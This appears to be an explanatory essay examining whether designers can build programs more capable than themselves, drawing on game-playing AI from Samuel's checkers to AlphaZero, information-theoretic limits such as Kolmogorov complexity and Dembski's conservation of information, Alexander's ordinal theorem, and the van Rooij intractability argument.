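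Samuel wasn't a checkers master, so the program didn't have to play at master level to beat him. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong player from Connecticut, but Nealey won their rematch. Computers took much longer to match the best players. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) dates the program Chinook's success against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, to 1994.

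In a 1960 article in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener used game-playing machines, including Samuel's, to argue that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations. He feared they might do harm before anyone could stop them. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in. Samuel was writing about where a machine's goals and rules come from, while Wiener's claim was about how well it performs. Samuel had put in the goal of winning and a procedure for learning, but not the final weights or the moves that beat him. His reply therefore doesn't support the ability version.

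Samuel's list of features still contained a lot of human knowledge about checkers. Around 2000, Kumar Chellapilla and David Fogel did without most of it by evolving neural networks to score positions. Each network received the pieces on the 32 playable squares and the difference between the two sides' piece counts. A standard search looked a few moves ahead and used the network's scores to choose a move.

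The two researchers started with fifteen random networks. In each generation, every network produced one mutated copy, and each of the thirty then played five games against opponents drawn at random from the group. The fifteen with the best total scores survived. Selection used only these totals, with no information about which games a network had won or which moves had been good. After 840 generations, about six months on a desktop computer, the best network played 165 games against people on a gaming website. It earned an expert rating, higher than more than 99 percent of the site's players. Neither researcher was an expert at the game. A critique on TalkOrigins, a website about evolution, uses these networks as a counterexample to the "law of conservation of information" proposed by William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design.

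### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Chess once looked out of reach for a machine that searched through moves, but Ashby's estimate of the search required was far too high. He imagined a position with ten pieces on each side and six moves available to each piece. A player moves only one piece at a time, so there are 60 options per turn and about 13 million sequences when looking two moves ahead for both players. A machine that examined a million sequences a second could search them all in 13 seconds. Ashby put the options at every turn at 6^10, as if a player moved all ten pieces at once, which gave 6^40 possibilities and a search lasting nearly a billion billion years.

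IBM's Deep Blue used custom chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. In 1997 it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match. Its programmers knew the rules and a great deal about search, and grandmasters helped them with opening moves, but none of the programmers played anywhere near as well as Kasparov.

IEEE Spectrum's *How Computer Chess Changed Programming* quotes one of Deep Blue's makers, who said they had won by "essentially, engineering" and not by discovering the essence of human intelligence. He added that brute force had won the match, although the search also had "a lot of selective elements". Some of the improvement since Kasparov's victory in 1996 came from better hardware. Kasparov wrote that IBM had doubled Deep Blue's processing power for the rematch. The improvement surprised McDermott, who had told his AI students the year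 before that computers were many years from challenging the best players (*How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, 1997).

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned most of what Deep Blue's makers had programmed by hand. As Yin and colleagues explain, it has a neural network that, for each position, assigns a probability to each move and predicts who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to explore the more promising continuations, and the move it selects is usually better than the one the network rated most probable. The program plays both sides of a game this way, then trains the network to predict the search's move choices and the eventual winner. The improved network guides the next round of games.

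DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules, the network design and the search method, but no human games. In chess, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a program already far stronger than any person, and won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. DeepMind used the same method to train separate networks for Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

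### Whether chess is too narrow a test

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the general lesson from Deep Blue in his November 2008 essay *Building Something Smarter*. Programmers couldn't have stored a good move for every position, because there are too many positions. Even if they had, a program that replayed its author's moves would play no better than its author. To get better moves, they had to write a program that searched for winning ones. They couldn't predict which move the program would make, but they could expect the move to be good by a standard they had chosen.

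AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, provides some evidence for this. Its first network learned to imitate strong players from 160,000 of their games and played at only about amateur third-dan level, according to Yin and colleagues. A network trained by self-play beat the first one in 80 percent of games, and adding a tree search brought AlphaGo to professional level.

Yudkowsky also rejected the reply that humans must be at least as good at chess as Deep Blue because they built it. By the same reasoning, he wrote, natural selection would react as fast as a human, because it built humans. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't have beaten Kasparov without it, whatever credit they deserve for its play.

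One reader objected that chess is a mathematical exercise unusually well suited to algorithms, and that computers were still far worse than people at tasks such as recognising faces. On this view, only building a general AI would show that people can build one. McDermott had similarly reported in 1997 that many people rushed to say Deep Blue's victory had no bearing on the future of AI.

Despite the objection, a single program that outplays its designers is enough to refute the ability version as a general rule. A defender can retreat to the claim that no designer can build something with greater *general* intelligence. Deep Blue provides little evidence about this, since its makers were better than it at everything except chess. Games also suit Ashby's method unusually well, because the rules are complete, a computer can play out a game with very little computation, and nobody disputes who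 won. A test for good scientific judgment is much harder to write and may take years to apply.

Ashby thought chess was a misleading test for the opposite reason. Moving a rook by one square can abruptly change the value of a position. In most natural problems a small change has a small effect, which makes the search easier. How hard a problem is to search is separate from how hard success is to recognise, and chess is unusual in both.

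In 2007, much experience supported the objection. Hall described half a century of programs that either learned from experience within a predefined area or were general only because people had programmed them to be. AlphaZero weakened that generalisation by mastering three games with one method, though people still had to supply the rules of each. General-purpose language models have weakened it much further.

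### The cost of designing a player and of playing a game

Samuel's program needed only ten hours of machine time to learn, as long as twenty games if a game took half an hour. But Samuel's own work also counts toward the resources used to create it. At the brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, one working year of 2,000 hours comes to 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The IBM 704 he used performed about 40,000 instructions a second, or 1.4 × 10^9 in ten hours, which is trillions of times less.

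The networks evolved over 840 generations, with thirty players per generation playing five games each, for a total of 126,000 games. The best network searched further ahead when it played people, which took more computation per game, so evolving it took somewhat less than 126,000 times the computation of one game against a person.

AlphaZero's chess training used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, for about nine hours to generate 44 million games. That is 45,000 chip-hours, not counting a few newer chips that updated the network. In the match against Stockfish, it ran on four of the older chips and had three hours of thinking time per game, plus a few seconds for each move. If it used the three hours, one game took about 12 chip-hours, so training used as much chip time as about 3,750 match games. Training could include so many games, which are the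 trials in the search formula, because each took under four chip-seconds, about a twelve-thousandth of the chip time for a match game.

Deep Blue had no comparable training run, and people did most of the work of designing it. Suppose five people worked on it and its predecessors for twelve years. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, their working hours come to 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If examining a position took 10,000 operations, a game with 10^4 seconds of search took 2 × 10^16 operations.

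| Program | Part of the design cost counted | Equivalent number of games |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | Machine time for learning | 20 |
| Evolved checkers networks | Machine time for evolution | Up to 126,000 |
| AlphaZero, chess | Machine time for self-play | 3,750 |
| Deep Blue | Engineers' work | About 20 million |

In every row, designing the program took far more computation than playing one game. If the programs ran for 10^9 seconds, which stands for a human lifetime, Deep Blue's engineers would still have used about 200 times as much computation as the machine. Uncertainty about the brain's computation puts that ratio anywhere from 2 to 20,000. AlphaZero's four chips, however, would use 1.1 million chip-hours in that time, about 25 times what its chess training took.

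Counting the researchers' work brings the total for creating AlphaZero much closer to the total for running it. Ten people working for three years would add 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Thirty years of play on four chips, each capable of 9.2 × 10^13 simple operations a second, comes to at most 3.7 × 10^23. The errors in both estimates are large enough that either total could be the larger.

The ratio of the resources used to design a program to the resources needed to run it can also change without any change in the level of play. Yudkowsky and Rogstad note in *Deep Blue* that later programs play much better chess than Deep Blue with much less computing power. When programmers reduce the computing power a program needs, the ratio goes up, even if the improvement took them only an afternoon.

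## Proofs about programs that produce other programs

Even AlphaZero appears to fit the information version of the claim, which says that a designer must hold at least as much information as the target. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess and a procedure for learning, and the resulting network plays far better than they could. But by the standard mathematical measure of a program's information, the network contains hardly more than the short code that trained it. Results like this make the information version look unavoidable, so we need to examine their assumptions and scope.

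### Kolmogorov complexity

A string of a million zeros has very low Kolmogorov complexity, because the shortest program that outputs it is about a line long. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the string will output it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal definition and notes that changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed constant, which is the same for every object. This works because a program in one language can always begin with a translator for the other.

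A limit on design follows almost at once. If a program p turns an input y into an object x, then p and y together already describe x. Writing K(x) for the complexity of x,

K(x) ≤ length of p + length of y + c,

where the constant c covers the instruction to run p on y. A deterministic process therefore can't produce anything more complex than itself and its inputs combined, apart from that constant.

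Self-play training can be a process of this kind. Suppose a network has 50 million weights of 16 bits each, or 800 million bits in total, and the training code, the rules of the game and the random seed take up one million bits. Anyone with those million bits could rerun the training and get exactly the same weights, so the complexity of the weights is at most about a million bits. This assumes that a computer would repeat the run exactly. If thousands of chips finish their games in an unpredictable order and the order affects the result, a record of that order counts as part of the input.

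Finzi and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's weights form a large file and it plays better than any person, yet classical theories of information imply that it learned little or nothing.

A program that keeps rewriting itself faces the same limit. The original program and the number n are enough to describe its nth version, and n takes about log2 n bits to write down, or about 30 bits after a billion rewrites. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Yampolskiy cites a proof by Mahoney that the complexity of the nth version grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Yampolskiy took this to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

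By this measure, the information version is true of every deterministic design process, provided that all its inputs, including data, random numbers and the designer's knowledge, count as part of the process. But the limit compares only amounts of information, so a disk full of random bits can meet it as well as a library can. The human genome can hold at most 775 megabytes, so the plan from which a human brain grows would fit on a memory stick, leaving aside the cell that reads it.

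### Why low complexity does not mean low ability

Yudkowsky argued in *Complexity and Intelligence* that the limit is real but has little to do with intelligence. Suppose the laws of physics take 500 bits to write down. A program of about that length could simulate the whole universe, including every planet and civilisation, so the universe has a complexity of about 500 bits. The Earth alone has a much higher complexity, because a program that outputs only the Earth must also specify where in the universe to find it. If complexity measured ability, one planet would have more ability than the universe that contains it.

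He also imagined a computer program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, makes them compete and prints the winner. The winner may have an intricate body and clever behaviour, but its complexity is no greater than the tournament code's. A few million random changes to the winner's genes would increase its complexity enormously and most likely ruin the organism.

One real connection between complexity and ability involves the halting problem, the task of telling whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve it in every case, but suppose a solver gets the right answer for all programs of up to m bits. We could then write a new program that uses the solver to check each of those programs, runs the ones that halt, and prints something that none of them prints. The new program also halts. If it were m bits or shorter, it would be one of the programs it runs, so its output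 would have to differ from itself, which is impossible. The new program must therefore be longer than m bits. Since it consists of the solver and a short extra routine, the solver can't be much shorter than m bits either.

Yudkowsky calls it a non sequitur when people infer that a mind can become better at mathematics only by taking in complexity from outside, so that an AI closed off from the world could not improve itself. A solver needs a certain complexity to cover all programs up to a given length, but adding complexity, such as random bits, needn't help it cover more. He would be astonished if a machine with 500 internal states solved the problem for every machine with up to 50, so the limit is far above what a real solver is likely to achieve. Yampolskiy's inference about self-improving programs has the same gap, because a version with hardly any extra complexity may still be much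 better at its task.

It is also unclear what mathematical ability a closed mind would gain from the outside world. With unlimited memory, it could generate every possible sensory experience up to some length and work out its own reaction to each. It could also simulate a universe, wait for a civilisation of mathematicians to evolve and read their books. Yudkowsky supposes that the program for such a universe might take 400 bits. The person who typed it in would be far more complex than the civilisation but much worse at mathematics. A mind still needs observation to learn which world it lives in. A medical AI, for example, needs facts about human bodies that it could not work out by reflection, but its designers can let it collect them.

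We also can't tell from information limits which methods produce improvement. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that these limits apply even to methods that favour short programs. On its account, nothing makes a system improve if it only learns to reproduce its own output. To improve, it also needs a way to propose changes and to judge them by a standard other than matching that output.

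### The work that a short description leaves out

Yudkowsky's closed mind has unlimited memory and time, and without them a short description may be nearly useless. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of the time needed to turn a short description into the object it describes, called logical depth. An object's logical depth is the running time of the fastest program that outputs it and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program. The limit on length excludes programs that simply contain a copy of the object, and the margin s keeps the measure from depending on a very slow shortest program when a slightly longer one is much faster.

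*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) illustrates the difference between depth and complexity with a chess endgame table, which lists whether each position with a few pieces left is won, drawn or lost. The rules of chess and of optimal play determine every entry, so the table has low complexity. Filling it in takes an enormous amount of calculation, so it is deep. A random string has the highest complexity possible for its length, but it is shallow because the shortest way to produce it is to copy it out.

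Another of Sunehag's examples shows how information and work can replace each other. Suppose a test accepts exactly one string of n bits, and a program tries the strings in order until the test accepts one. If n = 40 and the right string comes last, the program needs 2^40 tests, about 1.1 trillion. If someone reveals the first 20 bits, it needs about a million. Each further bit halves the work, and with all 40 bits the program needs one test. A different search procedure might need fewer tests.

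Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count the computation used in a search. Given the test, "try every string until one passes" is a complete description of the answer, and it takes only a few lines. A person who has the test therefore has essentially all the information and lacks only the computation to use it. The designer of Ashby's lock-opening machine was in this position, having specified how to recognise success but not the combination. If designers had a reliable test for intelligence, they would meet the information version of the requirement for any target small enough for a search to reach. They would still need the computation, and writing the test could itself be very hard.

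Sunehag uses the term acquisition depth for the depth of the task of giving a system some required capability. In our terms, it is the least work needed to design the system when the designer starts with hardly more information than the shortest description. That work can reduce the computation needed to run the system later. An endgame table is slow to build, but looking up a position in it is almost instant. A neural network that has learned the values a chess engine's search gives to moves can play strongly without searching at all. Such a network can have low complexity even though its file is large, because short code is enough to reproduce it by repeating the training. Someone who wants to play without waiting for the training may need the whole file.

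Depth could in principle support the computation version of the claim, by showing that finding a mind takes a minimum amount of work. But lower bounds are much harder to prove than upper bounds. A single successful run, such as evolution's, gives an upper bound because it shows that the work it used is enough. A lower bound requires ruling out every faster method that starts with the same information.

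Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called "epiplexity", the amount of structure that a learner with a fixed amount of computation can extract from data. They illustrate it with Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules determine how patterns of cells change on a grid. A learner with unlimited computation could just apply the rules, but a limited one does better by learning which shapes persist, how they move and what happens when they collide. It gains knowledge that nobody wrote into the rules. Computation can create information in this sense, which is much closer to what people mean when they say that AlphaZero learned chess.

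How much a learner gains depends on what it can already do. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the measure to language models that generate their own training data. A model finds nothing new in data that is too simple and can't distinguish data that is too hard from noise.

### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann thought about machines that build machines in the late 1940s, before anyone had defined Kolmogorov complexity. He was puzzled that machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and evolve into more complex forms. His proposed answer, quoted by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, was that there is a critical size below which "complication is degenerative", so that each machine makes a simpler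 one. Above that size, machines can build others as complex as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive".

Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine has two parts, the working machinery and a tape that describes the machinery. The machinery builds whatever the tape describes, then copies the tape and attaches the copy to the new machine. Because it copies the tape without interpreting it, the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

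If someone adds a description of an extra part to the tape, the machine will build a child with a part that it lacks itself, and the child's tape will include the new description. This doesn't break the Kolmogorov limit, because the extra information was already on the parent's tape. It might have come from an engineer or from a random copying error, as in evolution. Either way, the parent didn't have to be capable of everything its child can do.

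Von Neumann never defined "complication" exactly. He described it as "the potentiality to do things", which is closer to ability than to the length of a description. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring the threshold by the shortest description of a machine that can reproduce itself. By either definition, the builder must reach a fixed minimum, much like the one Kelly's frog fails to reach, however complex the thing it builds. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that language models face a similar threshold. To keep improving without outside help, a model might have to obtain and use an adequate description of its own workings. They have no numerical measure of this threshold.

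### Conservation of information in search

Dembski's "law of conservation of information", which TalkOrigins disputed with the evolved checkers networks, has a precise form in papers he wrote with the engineer Robert Marks. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, compare a search with blind guessing. If a blind guess succeeds with probability p and the search succeeds with probability q, then

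active information = log2(q/p).

They give the example of a lock with five wheels of ten digits each. Someone who tries eight different combinations at random has a chance of 8 in 100,000 of opening it. Someone who knows that every digit is even has only 3,125 combinations to choose from, so eight tries give a chance of 8 in 3,125. That is 32 times as high, so the knowledge provides five bits of active information. Active information can also be negative, as when someone wrongly believes that all the digits are odd and so does worse than someone guessing at random.

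Suppose the target is one item among 2^20, or about a million, so p = 2^-20. A search that succeeds half the time has q = 1/2 and active information of log2(2^-1 / 2^-20) = 19 bits.

A search can also get those 19 bits without knowledge, because a blind search that tries half of the items without repeating any also succeeds half the time. Dembski and Marks accept this, and calculate that a search gains about log2 Q bits from making Q guesses. In the example, the 19 bits could come from a good hint or from 524,288 guesses. The measure therefore combines information and computation unless both searches get the same number of guesses, as they do in Dembski's *The Conservation of Information* (2006).

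Dembski compares a successful search to following a treasure map. The map makes the treasure easy to find, but most conceivable maps are wrong, so someone first had to find the right one. His theorem concerns this "search for a search". Suppose the searches in a collection have an average probability of success p. At most a fraction p/q of them can succeed with probability q or more, because otherwise they alone would raise the average above p. In the example, this is 2^-20 divided by 2^-1, or at most one search in 524,288. Finding such a search blindly is at least a 19-bit problem, so it adds at least as much difficulty as the search removes. A search for a search for a search doesn't make the problem any easier.

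*The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) proves a stronger result by counting every probability distribution over the possible answers as a search and treating them all as equally likely. This makes good searches far rarer. With 2^20 items and q = 1/2, only one search in 2^1,048,575 is good, so finding one blindly is a problem of more than a million bits.

Dembski concluded that the information in a successful search must come from an earlier source, either an intelligence or something that already contained it. Applied to minds, this would be a strong version of the claim, with information as the resource. Whatever found the design of the human brain would have needed to start with as much information as the search supplied.

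### Searches that nature does not contain

The biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English don't dispute the theorems. In *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), they write that the issue is what follows from them. The average covers every conceivable search, and in *Fitness surfaces and searches* they point out that most of these don't resemble evolution because they ignore fitness. Some even move toward organisms that are worse at surviving.

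To show how much difference this makes, they describe an imaginary organism with 1,000 DNA bases. Each base can change to any of three others, so the organism has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by one base. At each step it moves to the fittest neighbour, or stays where it is if none is fitter. If the target is the fittest sequence of all, the organism will be there after one step from any of 3,001 starting points, the target itself and its 3,000 neighbours. Its chance of success is therefore about 3,001 times that of a blind guess, which amounts to about 11.6 bits of active information. The organism gains these bits just by tending to move toward higher fitness, without anyone having to choose a helpful arrangement of fitnesses.

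With more steps, the result depends on how smooth the fitness surface is, meaning how close similar sequences are in fitness. In the smoothest case, where there are no lower peaks to get stuck on, about 1.2 × 10^107 starting points lead to the target within 49 steps, which is about 356 bits. English also simulated the worst kind of surface, where each sequence's fitness is unrelated to its neighbours'. The organism soon got stuck, but typically at a sequence fitter than 99.98 percent of all sequences.

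Felsenstein and English attribute the smoothness of real fitness surfaces to physics, where most influences are local and weaken with distance. *Conservation of arguments*, a later post on the same blog, gives the example that mutations in genes for earwax rarely affect the kidneys. On a completely random surface, changing one base would be as disruptive as changing three quarters of the genome, or more than two billion bases in humans.

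The mathematician Olle Häggström had raised much the same objection to an earlier argument in Dembski's book *No Free Lunch* (2002). The book relies on a theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready that, averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better than any other. *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (Häggström, 2005) explains the theorem with a shuffled deck of cards spread face down. If we want to find the ace of spades by turning over as few cards as possible, no method of choosing the next card is better than any other, because we can't learn where the ace is among the remaining cards from the ones we have seen. Averaging over all possible fitness surfaces has the same effect, since it makes the fitness of each DNA sequence independent of all the others.

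Häggström then imagines that biologists measure the fitness of 1,000 pairs of neighbouring sequences. The two values in each pair are close, while values from different pairs usually differ a lot. The biologists would conclude that similar sequences tend to have similar fitness. Under the uniform average, however, the measurements would be an enormous coincidence, and the rest of the surface would be as disordered as before. The average includes smooth surfaces but gives them so little weight that no realistic amount of evidence could show that the surface is smooth.

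Dembski and Marks justify equal weights by an old principle that, without prior information, we should treat all possibilities as equally probable. Häggström denies that uniform distributions have any special status, and notes that they rarely describe physical or biological systems well. Dembski had argued that if the real fitness surface isn't typical of a uniform distribution, a designer must have arranged it. Häggström answers that similar causes often have similar effects, and that science has ordinary explanations for this.

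A defender can still ask why physics produces smooth surfaces, a question Felsenstein and English leave to cosmologists. The answer makes no difference to the information version, because engineers work under the same physics as evolution did and can rely on the same smoothness. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, Dembski presents a newer monograph on the law. According to its subtitle, search processes only redistribute existing information. Even if that is right, it doesn't establish how much computation the redistribution takes.

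### Alexander's theorem about parents and children

Natural selection is a counterexample to the ability version as a general rule, but a narrower claim could still hold for designers who understand what they are making. The mathematician Samuel Allen Alexander proved a claim of this kind in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020). If a machine creates a second machine, knows the second machine's code, and knows that everything the second machine knows is true, then the creator must be more intelligent than its creation by a certain measure of mathematical knowledge.

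The measure uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past the finite ones. The smallest infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Alexander represents ordinals by computer programs that print other programs. He starts a collection with a program that prints nothing, then adds programs that print only programs already in the collection. We can call the programs in this collection notations. Each notation's ordinal is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints.

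| Notation | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | 0 |
| P1 | P0 | 1 |
| P2 | P1 | 2 |
| Pω | P0, P1, P2 and so on forever | ω |
| Pω+1 | Pω | ω + 1 |

Pω is a short program with a loop. Writing it takes a small insight, because the programmer has to notice the pattern in P0, P1 and P2 and find a way to print every program that follows it. Larger ordinals require further insights like this, and Alexander argues that finding them involves creativity and the ability to generalise. No machine can print every notation, because a program that did so would itself be a notation. It would therefore print itself, and its ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

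A machine's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal denoted by a program that the machine knows to be an ordinal notation. The machines are highly idealised. A machine "knows" a fact if it would eventually state it when given unlimited time to list everything it knows, and it knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. It is truthful if everything it knows is true.

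Suppose a truthful machine X creates a truthful machine Y, and X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. The proof that X has a higher rank than Y takes four steps.

1. From Y's code, X can write a program P that prints every notation Y would list if it spent eternity listing the ones it knows. X doesn't have to run P.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything P prints is a notation. It follows that P is a notation too, and X knows this.
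3. The ordinal of P is the smallest one greater than those of all the notations Y knows. By definition, that is Y's rank.
4. X's rank is greater than the ordinal of every notation X knows, including P. It is therefore greater than Y's rank.

For example, if Y recognised only P0, P1, P2 and the other finite cases, its rank would be ω. X could write a program that prints everything on Y's list, recognise that program as a notation with ordinal ω, and so have rank at least ω + 1.

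Ordinals can't decrease forever, so there is no endless series of machines in which each creates the next, knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. Alexander had already published the theorem in a more formal paper, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, where he took it as a reason to doubt that machines would keep designing more and more intelligent machines. But such a series can be extremely long. A machine of rank ω could have a child of rank one trillion, which leaves room for a trillion further generations.

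### Ways around the theorem

Alexander describes an exception for machines that work together. If two machines each write part of a child machine and keep their code secret from each other, neither knows all of the child's code. Each can still trust the child if it trusts its partner, and the theorem no longer requires the child to rank below them. But if one earlier machine created both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child still ranks below that ancestor. Secrecy between parents is an odd reason for a child to be able to outrank them, and this suggests that the theorem is mainly about what a creator can vouch for.

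Rank also doesn't measure speed. As Alexander points out, a child might solve problems so much faster than its parent that the parent couldn't feasibly simulate it. Even if the child proves a theorem in a second and the parent would need a thousand years, the parent can still have the higher rank, because the definition sets no time limit. Kolmogorov complexity also leaves out the work needed to get from a short description to a result. In practice, people who want a more intelligent machine usually care about what it can do in a limited time.

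The most important exception is a creator that can't certify what it makes. A machine that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself, and the copy has the same rank. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the machine can't know that the copy is truthful. The logician William Reinhardt showed that an idealised machine can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

A parent can even produce a child that outranks it by making a lucky guess. Suppose the parent can't tell, by reasoning from what it already knows, whether some program is a notation. It can still copy itself and add "this program is a notation" to what the copy accepts as true. If the guess is right and the notation's ordinal is at least as high as the parent's rank, the child is truthful and outranks its parent. If the guess is wrong, the child accepts something false.

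Choosing a design at random doesn't avoid the theorem as long as the parent knows that the result will be truthful, because it must then know this about every design it might pick. A child might also learn after it is created. Alexander notes that at any given time it has made only finitely many observations, so one could tell them to the parent and repeat the proof. But this compares the child with a parent that has the same observations, and a parent without them may fall behind.

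Engineers rarely have the certainty that Alexander's theorem requires. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program, called the Gödel machine, that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang and colleagues report that today's self-improving systems rely on statistical estimates and performance tests instead of such proofs. The people who train a large neural network can read all its weights, but they can't prove that all its statements will be true, so the theorem doesn't require the network to rank below them.

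## The argument that learning a human-like mind from data is intractable

Evolution's success gives only an upper bound on the computation needed to find a mind. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* for a lower bound on one design process, learning from examples of human behaviour. They conclude that no feasible amount of computation can produce a human-like mind this way, whatever the learning method.

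Proponents of this argument accept that thinking may be a form of computation, and that a program that behaves like a person could exist. They claim that finding such a program by learning from human data is computationally intractable. If they are right, a strong form of the computation version holds for this kind of learning, because the program could take little computation to run and still take too much to find.

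### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, n. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps never exceeds a constant multiple of a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Otherwise, it is intractable. The last column of the table assumes a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second, about as fast as El Capitan.

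| n | n² steps | 2^√n steps | 2^n steps | Time for 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 625 | 32 | 3.4 × 10^7 | Under a billionth of a second |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40,000 years |
| 400 | 160,000 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 2.6 × 10^120 | 8 × 10^94 years |
| 2,500 | 6.3 × 10^6 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 3.8 × 10^752 | 10^727 years |

If a problem takes 2^n steps for an input of n bits, a computer twice as fast can handle an input only one bit longer in the same time. A problem that takes 2^√n steps is also intractable, because 2^√n eventually outgrows every power of n. Yet at n = 2,500, a computer that runs 10^18 steps per second would solve it in about a millisecond. Intractability describes how fast the number of steps grows with the input, so we can't work out from it alone how many steps an input of a particular size would take.

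Researchers usually argue that a problem is intractable by showing that it is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, it can check whether a proposed timetable satisfies everyone's constraints. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give us one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP. Lecture slides by van Rooij (2018) described NP-hard problems as needing exponential time or worse, but P ≠ NP implies only that they need more than polynomial time.

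To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one translates a problem already known to be NP-hard into it. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a parent who has to schedule a family's activities and a child who colours maps with three crayons so that no two neighbouring areas have the same colour. Suppose the parent finds a quick way to turn any scheduling problem into a map, and to turn the coloured map back into a schedule. If the child could colour every map quickly, the parent could solve every scheduling problem quickly. Scheduling is NP-hard, so colouring must be too.

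The parent needs a child who can colour *every* map, including the odd ones that come from schedules. A child who was good only at maps of real countries would be no help, and we couldn't infer from the hardness of scheduling how hard those maps are to colour.

### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw examples from a probability distribution D. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of n bits, with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in *s*. The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is as follows.

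**Given:** a size limit K and a way of sampling from D.

**Task:** find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where the situations *s* come from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of choosing behaviours at random. The quantities δ(n) and ε(n) can be small, but for large n each must be at least 1/n^d for some constant d.

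This is a very weak requirement. Suppose 256 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like in any given situation, so that random choice succeeds 25 percent of the time. If n = 100 and both δ and ε are 1/n, Ingenia needs a program that succeeds 26 percent of the time, and only one attempt in a hundred has to find such a program.

The conditions also favor Ingenia in other ways. The data contain no errors, a suitable program is certain to exist, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that every candidate program runs in polynomial time. Any intractability must therefore come from finding the program rather than running it.

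### The proof

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We can sample pairs (x, y) from some distribution, where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and we have a size limit k. We also know that one of two cases holds:

- Some efficient program of size at most k always predicts y correctly from x.
- No program of size at most k, however slow, predicts y correctly with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

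The task is to find out which case holds. For n = 100 and c = 1/2, the limit in the second case is 1/2 + 1/1,024, or about 50.1 percent, so the choice is between a perfect program and results barely better than guessing. Van Rooij and colleagues derive the intractability of even this choice from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, in which Hirahara proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard. Hirahara's proof uses randomised translations, so the conclusion depends on an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, namely that even methods which use random numbers and occasionally err can't solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

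Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction.

1. Suppose that a learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K = k.
3. Run M on samples from this instance. It returns a program, which may or may not predict well.
4. Test the program on fresh samples. Repeat the run and the test many times, and keep the program with the best score.
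5. If the best program does clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

In the first case, M must sometimes find a program that beats chance by ε(n). With n = 100 and δ = ε = 1/100, the probability that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. A million fresh samples are enough to tell a program that is right 51 percent of the time from one that is right 50.1 percent of the time. In the second case, no such program exists. The procedure therefore gives the right answer with high probability in polynomial time. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, M can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

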